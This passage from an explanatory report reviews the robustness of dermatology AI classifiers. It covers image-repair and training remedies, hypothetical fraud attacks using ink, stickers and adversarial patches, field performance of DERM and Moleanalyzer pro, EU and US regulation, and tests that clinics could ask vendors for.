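Grey world also works only if one colour cast covers the whole picture. A lens sticker tints only some areas, so a single set of gains cannot correct it. A large violet ink mark can make the colours worse. It adds blue to the average, so the software removes blue everywhere and turns the skin yellowish, even in a photograph that had no cast.

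### Repairing the image with a diffusion model

Blur and noise are harder to undo because they destroy detail. In *Diffusion Model Driven Test-Time Image Adaptation for Robust Skin Lesion Classification*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried to fill in the missing detail with a diffusion model trained on undamaged pictures of skin. A diffusion model is a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time.

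The diffusion method first adds noise to the damaged photograph, which hides much of the fault. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, each bringing the picture closer to the images the model was trained on. To keep the lesion's shape, the software repeatedly compares a coarse version of the result with a coarse version of the input and adjusts the result to match. The classifier scores both the original and the repaired picture, and the system keeps the answer with the higher confidence. The classifier doesn't need retraining, but the system must run a large network many times for each photograph.

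Hu and colleagues applied 14 simulated faults, each at five strengths, to dermoscopic test images with eight possible diagnoses. Swin-T in the table is a vision transformer.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted | After repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.5% | 55.3% | 56.7% | 12% |
| Swin-T | 71.2% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 28% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 73.3% | 66.4% | 68.1% | 24% |

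The gains of 1.39, 1.96 and 1.68 points are improvements over no repair, according to the paper's results, although its text describes them as improvements over DDA, an earlier diffusion method. The lead over DDA is only 0.5 to 0.8 points. The method did much better on ordinary skin photographs, where it recovered 59% to 74% of the lost accuracy. Corruption had reduced accuracy more on those photographs. Swin-T's accuracy fell from 42.8% to 22.8%, and repair raised it to 37.6%.

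A diffusion model can produce a plausible lesion that differs from the patient's. When Hu and colleagues left out the step that preserves the lesion's shape, ResNet-50's accuracy on blurred dermoscopic images was 48.4%, compared with 65.4% for the full method. Even with that step, the model might generate a uniform pigment network where blur had erased an irregular one. The confidence rule would not necessarily reject the altered image. If the blurred image scores 0.55 for melanoma and the repaired one 0.80 for nevus, the system reports a nevus.

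A smooth tint or a broad ink mark would probably also survive the repair, because both are still visible in the coarse version that the software tries to match.

### Breaking the link between background and diagnosis

When a network treats ink as a sign of melanoma, the photograph may be fine, and the remedy has to change what the network learns. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried this on the network they had deliberately trained on skewed data. They added a second output to detect ink from the network's internal values, and penalised the main network during training whenever that output succeeded. This reduced the bias on the Heidelberg images, where the ink on the nevi was real. The method requires labels showing which training images contain ink.

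Attia and Mukherjee avoid that labelling in CAMEO by changing the background of the training images. They started with an EfficientNet-B4 network trained on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000. They used its heat maps to estimate where the lesion was in each image, and copied the lesion unchanged onto textured synthetic skin in one of six tones, from very light to deep brown. They then trained a new network on both the originals and the copies. Because the background varies while the diagnosis stays the same, the background becomes less useful for predicting the diagnosis.

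Noise too faint to see shifted the heat map for about a quarter of the images, and the lesions in those images got two repainted copies instead of one.

| Measure | Ordinary training | CAMEO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Diagnoses changed by a new background | 19.8% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy lost to a new background (average of five training runs) | 8.2 points | 2.1 points |
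| Accuracy on 100 real images of darker skin | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy under a faint pixel attack (FGSM) | 8.5% | 19.3% |

CAMEO recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to new backgrounds, and the small difference on clean images could be due to chance. But the same software made both the training and test backgrounds, so the network had been trained on the kind of picture used to test it. On real photographs of darker skin, the gain was two images out of 100.

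Realistic skin tones were not essential either. A version with random colours scored 81.6% on the repainted test images, compared with 81.0% for CAMEO. Attia and Mukherjee take this as evidence that varying the background is what matters. Texture did matter, since an earlier version with flat, single-colour backgrounds scored only 56.4%.

They did not test ink. Repainting removes any ink beside the lesion from the copy, which should weaken any link the classifier has learned between ink and melanoma. The link would not disappear, because the original pictures stay in the training set and the software would keep any mark it wrongly included in the lesion's outline. Such errors are likely because its outlines only roughly matched those drawn by dermatologists.

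### Why training on pixel attacks may not help against ink

Adversarial training, which made ConvNeXt much more accurate under digital attack in the December 2025 benchmark, solves a narrower problem. It looks for network weights $\theta$ that minimise the error under the worst small change to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{|\delta_j| \leq \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

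The limit $\epsilon$ applies to every pixel value $j$. If the limit is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, dimming a photograph by 40% lowers a skin value from 200 to 120, a change ten times the limit, and dark ink can change a pixel even more. Training never includes changes of that size, so the network may classify images correctly under every change of up to 8 and still fail when values change by 80.

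The limit also leaves shortcuts intact. A change of 8 is too small to draw or erase an ink line, so ink predicts melanoma just as well throughout training.

Some protection may carry over from one disturbance to another. CAMEO's network had trained only on new backgrounds, but its accuracy under the pixel attack more than doubled, to 19.3%. That is still far below the 50% that guessing would give on that test set. In MedMNIST-C, protection also carried over only partly between the simulated faults.

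### Three remedies for brittle predictions

Maron and colleagues call a classifier brittle if small changes in the image can strongly affect its output. They tested three remedies in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (reprinted in full in Haggenmüller, *The Skin Classification Project*, 2023). They trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 to separate melanomas from nevi and repeated each training run five times.

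For the artificial test, software made 11 altered copies of each image by changing its orientation, zoom or brightness, and six more by combining several stronger changes. The natural test used at least two real photographs of each lesion. Some of these had no area in common, so the researchers sorted them by hand into groups that looked alike. A different sorting could have changed the results.

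All three networks had an AUROC of about 0.9, and single artificial changes hardly affected it. But ResNet-50's diagnosis changed in 3.5% to 12.2% of cases, depending on the alteration, and its score moved by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points on average. DenseNet-121 was slightly steadier, and VGG-16 was the steadiest. Every network was less steady on images from collections it had not trained on.

The first countermeasure was stronger data augmentation. Developers routinely rotate, zoom and brighten training images at random so that a network learns to ignore such changes. The researchers made these changes more extreme, which makes training longer or more complex but does not slow diagnosis.

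Test-time augmentation works on the photograph being diagnosed. The software made eight copies, using flips and zooms into the four corners, and averaged the network's scores. The network has to run once for each image, so the version described in *Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification*, which uses 23 altered copies plus the original, needs 24 runs.

Anti-aliasing changes the network itself. Convolutional networks shrink their internal maps, often by keeping every second value. If a row of values is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the network keeps 0, 0, 0, but if the image shifts by one position, it keeps 1, 1, 1. An anti-aliased network averages neighbouring values first, which gives 0.5 in both cases but loses some fine detail.

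On the artificial changes, all three remedies together made every network steadier without reducing its AUROC, and they helped more with rotation and zoom than with brightness. Anti-aliasing on its own made VGG-16 less steady. On the natural photographs, the gains were small or absent. Stronger augmentation made ResNet-50 slightly worse, and only test-time augmentation improved both steadiness and AUROC for every network. With every remedy, the networks still gave conflicting diagnoses for some pairs of photographs, including pairs that looked almost identical.

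The gap probably exists because the countermeasures use the same image changes as the artificial test. Real photographs also differ in focus, contact pressure and reflections, which rotated or brightened copies do not reproduce. Testing only on altered copies can therefore make a countermeasure look much more effective than it would be in a clinic.

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, test-time augmentation did not improve AUROC, perhaps because the model already averaged five networks. AUROC is also a poor measure of the benefit of augmentation, because steadier scores can prevent changes of diagnosis without improving the ranking of melanomas above nevi.

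A "model soup" combines several networks without having to run them all. Developers train the same architecture several times and average the weights into one network. Haggenmüller includes a test of soups with eight convolutional architectures on the SAM-C and SAM-P images from the benchmark by Maron and colleagues. Predictions were steadier under small image changes, with the flip rate falling from 67% of AlexNet's for single networks to 53% for soups. On low-quality images, the soups made 93.4% as many errors as AlexNet, practically the same as the 93.5% for single networks.

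### Withholding an uncertain diagnosis

After the network produces a score, the system can still withhold a diagnosis and refer the patient to a doctor. This works only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Young and colleagues adjusted their model's confidence on one set of images and tested it on photographs from a Veterans Affairs hospital. They expected 90.7% accuracy but measured 77.2%, so the model made about two and a half times as many errors as expected.

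Having the model answer only the cases it was most confident about did not rule out errors. On a benchmark of 100 dermoscopic images, its eighth most confident answer was wrong. Training a network to abstain worked no better than using ordinary confidence scores. The model was also about as confident on two types of keratosis absent from its training data as it was on melanomas.

Software can instead measure how unfamiliar an image is. Attia and Mukherjee compared the network's internal values for each new image with those for its training images and flagged 37 of the 100 images of darker skin as unfamiliar. The ordinary network classified 81% of the other 63 correctly, but about 35% of the flagged ones. A second network, trained on more images, classified about 76% of the flagged images correctly, so a flag does not mean that every classifier will fail.

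The filter flagged only 7% of the ordinary HAM10000 test images. If a clinic used it to withhold automated diagnoses, patients with darker skin would go without one about five times as often. It might also miss an attack, since a photograph with a faint tint or a small ink dot may still resemble the training images closely enough to pass.

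## What does this mean for using dermatology AI in clinics and at home?

For most clinics, accidental disturbances are probably a bigger problem than deliberate attacks. The harm from either depends largely on who examines the patient after the classifier's result. A false alarm usually leads to another examination, which can correct it, but a missed melanoma may not get one, especially when someone relies on an app alone.

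### Who would attack, and why?

The clearest motive for attacking a classifier is money. Finlayson and colleagues point out that US dermatologists earn a fee for each procedure, which rewards unnecessary surgery. They cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent such fraud, an insurer could pay for an excision only if a classifier confirmed from a dermoscopic image that it was needed. A dishonest dermatologist would then profit from making harmless moles look malignant to the classifier. If the moles were borderline cases, a human reviewer would have little chance of noticing the deception.

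Insurers could gain from false negatives, because fewer positive results mean fewer operations to pay for. But an insurer normally receives a finished image and would have to alter its pixels, whereas a clinician controls the skin, the light and the camera. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an eye doctor who puts a patterned sticker on the camera lens so that every patient tests positive.

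They also tested digital patches on a melanoma classifier, a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 87.6% on clean images. A patch optimised on a separately trained network of the same architecture reduced accuracy to 1.4%. A control patch made from an ordinary lesion image reduced accuracy to 67.5%, so covering part of the picture accounts for only about 20 points of the 86-point loss. The sticker test on three apps had no such control. However, software pasted the digital patches into stored images, so the result does not show that a printed patch would work through a camera.

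One objection to treating these attacks as a fraud risk is that someone with access to the patient or the record has easier ways to commit fraud. A dermatologist could bill for a procedure they never performed, or submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a type of attack as a security problem should be able to give at least one convincing example of when it would be used.

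Finlayson and colleagues reply that swapping photographs is risky because skin images are often as unique as fingerprints, so software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and with those of other patients. An altered picture of the right mole would pass both checks. They also suggest that cameras store a digital fingerprint of each image as soon as it is taken. This would reveal later changes to the pixels, but not ink or a sticker that was on the skin when the picture was taken.

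This reply deals with swapped photographs but not with selective ones. Moleanalyzer pro changed its answer on 7.5% of repeat photographs, and a dishonest operator could photograph a borderline mole several times and submit only the picture that gave the desired result. If each photograph independently had a 30% chance of a malignant result, five photographs would have an 83% chance of producing at least one. An insurer could require the system to keep every photograph, and could check pathology reports for dermatologists whose excisions nearly always turn out benign. The financial motive is therefore credible, but a physical attack would rarely be the easiest way to act on it.

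The motive for an attack is even weaker at home. People have no obvious reason to fool their own app, and anyone else would need access to the phone.

Finlayson and colleagues call their scenarios hypothetical, and it is unclear whether anyone has attacked a dermatology product outside a laboratory. A lack of reports would not be very reassuring, because a successful attack could look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

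Clinic staff can change a classifier's input by accident. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of DERM, a system that sorts suspicious lesions for urgent referral or discharge, at two hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS). A routine audit found that staff had taken a small number of images with an unapproved, non-polarised dermatoscope, which changed the light in a way that can hide diagnostic clues.

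### What lower accuracy means for 1,000 lesions

Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. With the specificity that Moleanalyzer pro had without and with surgical ink, the number of false alarms among the other 980 would be

$$980 \times (1 - 0.841) \approx 156 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 980 \times (1 - 0.458) \approx 531.$$

If every lesion had ink beside it, about one in 28 flagged lesions would be a melanoma, compared with about one in nine without ink, and doctors might start to ignore the warnings. If only one lesion in ten had ink, there would be about 38 extra false alarms instead of 375.

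The next table adds the error rates of DermoApp, the app that missed more melanomas with a sticker over the camera.

| Classifier and condition | False alarms | Missed melanomas | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moleanalyzer pro, no ink | 156 | 1 | 84.3% |
| Moleanalyzer pro, ink beside every lesion | 531 | 0 | 46.9% |
| DermoApp, no sticker | 78 | 7 | 91.5% |
| DermoApp, sticker on the camera | 59 | 17 | 92.4% |

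With the sticker, DermoApp would miss ten more melanomas, yet its overall accuracy would rise slightly. The rise means little because it comes from one fewer error among the 50 nevi in the experiment. But a clinic that monitored only overall accuracy would not notice the additional missed melanomas.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A false alarm can cause anxiety, an extra appointment and sometimes a scar, but a dermatologist or pathologist will usually correct the diagnosis. A patient with a missed melanoma may go home reassured and return only after the cancer has spread.

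### Second opinion, triage or app alone

When a specialist uses the classifier for a second opinion, the specialist's own examination limits the harm. Suppose a disturbance makes the classifier miss 17 of 20 melanomas, and a dermatologist independently recognises 80% of them. Both would miss only about three. The real number could be higher, because a doctor may be swayed by a reassuring score, or may make the same mistake as the classifier if they see only the same poor photograph.

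In triage, the classifier's output determines who sees a specialist. The 375 extra false alarms in the ink example would each become an urgent referral, which could delay appointments for people who do have cancer. A patient whose melanoma is missed could be discharged without further examination.

A second reader can catch some of these misses but also sends many patients without cancer to hospital. In the trusts that Thomas and colleagues studied, a dermatologist reviewed every patient whom DERM had marked for discharge. With the older version of the software, the reviewers sent 583 patients back for hospital assessment, and 12 had skin cancer. With the newer version, they sent back 734 patients, about 41% of those marked for discharge, and the hospitals found no cancers among them. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the evidence was strong enough to drop the second reading for low-risk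 lesions. But a second reading may still be valuable if a camera or lamp later develops a fault, even if it catches no cancers in normal use.

When someone uses an app without a clinician, nobody else can catch its mistakes. Thomas and colleagues cite an analysis of 43 smartphone apps that found a mean sensitivity of 28% and a mean specificity of 81% for melanoma. At that sensitivity, an app would miss about 14 of every 20 melanomas, even without any added perturbation. A benign result from an app is therefore not a good reason to delay having a changing mole examined.

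### How current systems perform in practice

Results from clinics vary widely, even for the same product. In the two Australian clinics that Miller and colleagues studied, Moleanalyzer pro had AUROCs of 0.602 and 0.615, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its sensitivity for melanoma was 63%, whereas European and American studies of the device reported 82% to 97%.

Poor photographs could have contributed to the gap, but other explanations are plausible. Doctors had already found every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy. Of the 114 melanomas, 85 were still confined to the top layer of the skin, and the rest were at most 1 mm thick. Miller and colleagues also suspect that the training images did not suit Australian patients. They did not compare good and poor photographs of the same lesions, so their results cannot separate these causes.

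Rikhye and Lin (2024) found that differences in the mix of skin conditions, rather than in demographics or image capture, explained why a dermatology model did worse in new settings. Their model used ordinary clinical photographs, so the finding may not fully apply to dermoscopy.

A larger comparison in *JAMA Dermatology*, published online in June 2026 and in the July issue, was designed to keep the uneven image quality of routine practice. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians and three AI models diagnosed cases from a set of 1,117, choosing among nine categories.

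| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |

PanDerm is a foundation model for dermatology. The version that used only dermoscopic images was better than physicians at separating benign from malignant lesions, with a specificity of 94% compared with their 65%, although the most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity. Giving the model more photographs and information lowered its accuracy, so extra input does not necessarily provide a safeguard.

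These results show that a modern model can do well on a set that includes imperfect pictures, but we can't tell how much accuracy it lost on those pictures without a good photograph of each lesion for comparison.

The largest body of field data comes from DERM, a system made by Skin Analytics. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for the company, covers 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. Sensitivity was between 94.6% and 98.1%, depending on the type of lesion. When DERM ruled out melanoma, it was right 99.9% of the time. But about 98% of the lesions with a known outcome were not melanomas, so ruling out melanoma for every one of those lesions would have been right about 98% of the time.

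DERM correctly identified 87.1% of the benign lesions that dermatologists had diagnosed by eye, but only 23.7% of the benign lesions that had been biopsied. This 63-point gap is larger than the 38-point drop in specificity caused by surgical ink in Heidelberg. If doctors start photographing a different mix of lesions, measured specificity can therefore change enough to be mistaken for the effect of a faulty camera, or to hide a real fault.

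The DERM figures also leave out many difficult pictures, such as those of lesions obscured by hair, tattoos or scars, which DERM's rules exclude. In a commentary on the earlier DERM study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) note that the system did not assess 24.7% of the patients and that the study did not break down the reasons. They also found that the recorded rate of skin cancer fell by 38% at one trust and 50% at the other between the two phases of the study, which suggests that some diagnoses were still pending. In their *Response*, the DERM team accepted part of the criticism about missing outcomes but said it did not substantially undermine the results.

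Unlike laboratory tests, field data include accidents as they occur in practice. High sensitivity over two years suggests that ordinary faults rarely caused DERM to miss cancers in those clinics, at least on the images it accepted. But a rare fault may barely change the average. If a fault affected 1% of photographs and lowered sensitivity for melanoma from 97% to 50%, overall sensitivity would fall by only about half a percentage point. That is within the margin of error for the 1,889 melanomas in the recent data, but it would mean about nine more missed melanomas. Results from ordinary use also cannot show how the system would respond to someone trying to fool it.

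### What the law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires medical software to give repeatable and reliable results. Developers of software for phones must also account for outside conditions such as changing light. The regulation also covers IT security, including protection against unauthorised access. However, it sets no limit on how much accuracy a classifier may lose when the light or camera changes.

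Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults in their surroundings, and to attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their output. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, which could include images taken through a patterned lens sticker. It is less clear whether the article covers the attacker in Finlayson and colleagues' example, a dermatologist who misuses a system they are authorised to use.

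These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them in July 2026 from 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Manufacturers can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the new date without meeting the duties, as long as they do not significantly change its design. A buyer in 2029 could therefore still get a system that nobody has tested against Article 15.

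The rules may also change again. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that medical devices stay within the high-risk rules after the 2026 amendments, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* allows the European Commission to limit specific duties where product law already gives equal protection. The Medical Device Regulation is under separate revision, and the Council of the European Union reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

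The high-risk rules cover only devices that need an outside body to assess them before sale. Manufacturers of most devices in Class I, the lowest class, certify their own products. Article 15 would therefore probably not apply to an app such as SkiniveMD while it remains in that class.

In the US, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity requirements for internet-capable medical devices since March 2023. A company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that keep the device secure, and list its software components. The section does not mention altered skin or lenses. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats to AI devices, but such guidance is not binding.

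US and UK regulators also require manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. Thomas and colleagues note that the regulators do not specify what data to collect, how often, or how to analyse it.

### Tests a buyer could ask for

A hospital or clinic can ask for stronger evidence than the law requires. The most useful tests compare photographs of the same lesions and apply the decision threshold the product will use in practice. They should count false alarms and missed melanomas separately.

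To test repeatability, an operator would photograph each lesion, lift the instrument away, put it back and photograph the lesion again. If about 7.5% of the diagnoses changed, the buyer would need roughly 300 lesions to measure that rate to within three percentage points. The same photographs would provide a baseline for the other tests.

Marked lesions are easy to include because surgeons already draw on many lesions before removing them. Staff could take two photographs before the marking and one after. Pathologists will examine the tissue anyway, so the test would cover confirmed melanomas as well as benign moles.

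Buyers should also ask for results from every combination of phone, dermatoscope and light mode that staff will use. The audit of DERM shows that staff can use the wrong instrument by mistake, so buyers should check whether the software rejects or flags the resulting images. Thomas and colleagues recommend a risk register that includes checks on the hardware in use. The manufacturer should also state what share of photographs the system rejects, because rejecting difficult ones can make a product look more accurate.

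The largest known gap in the evidence on DERM is how well it works across skin tones. Dermatologists often classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (very pale, burns easily) to type VI (deeply pigmented). In the study by Thomas and colleagues, only 94 lesions on skin of types V and VI had a final diagnosis, and none was a melanoma, so the study can't be used to estimate how many melanomas DERM would miss on darker skin. DERM recognised 39 of the 88 benign lesions in that group (44%).

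England's health technology adviser, NICE, has allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while its maker, Skin Analytics, collects more evidence. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists accuracy on black and brown skin as an essential evidence gap and calls for a healthcare professional to review those patients' lesions in the meantime. Filling this gap is becoming more urgent, since Skin Analytics announced in October 2026 that the NHS in South East England was introducing autonomous use of DERM across the region.

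Buyers should ask how many melanomas the system was tested on for each skin tone, as well as what percentage it detected. If it found all ten melanomas in a group, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, but the 95% confidence interval would extend down to about 72%.
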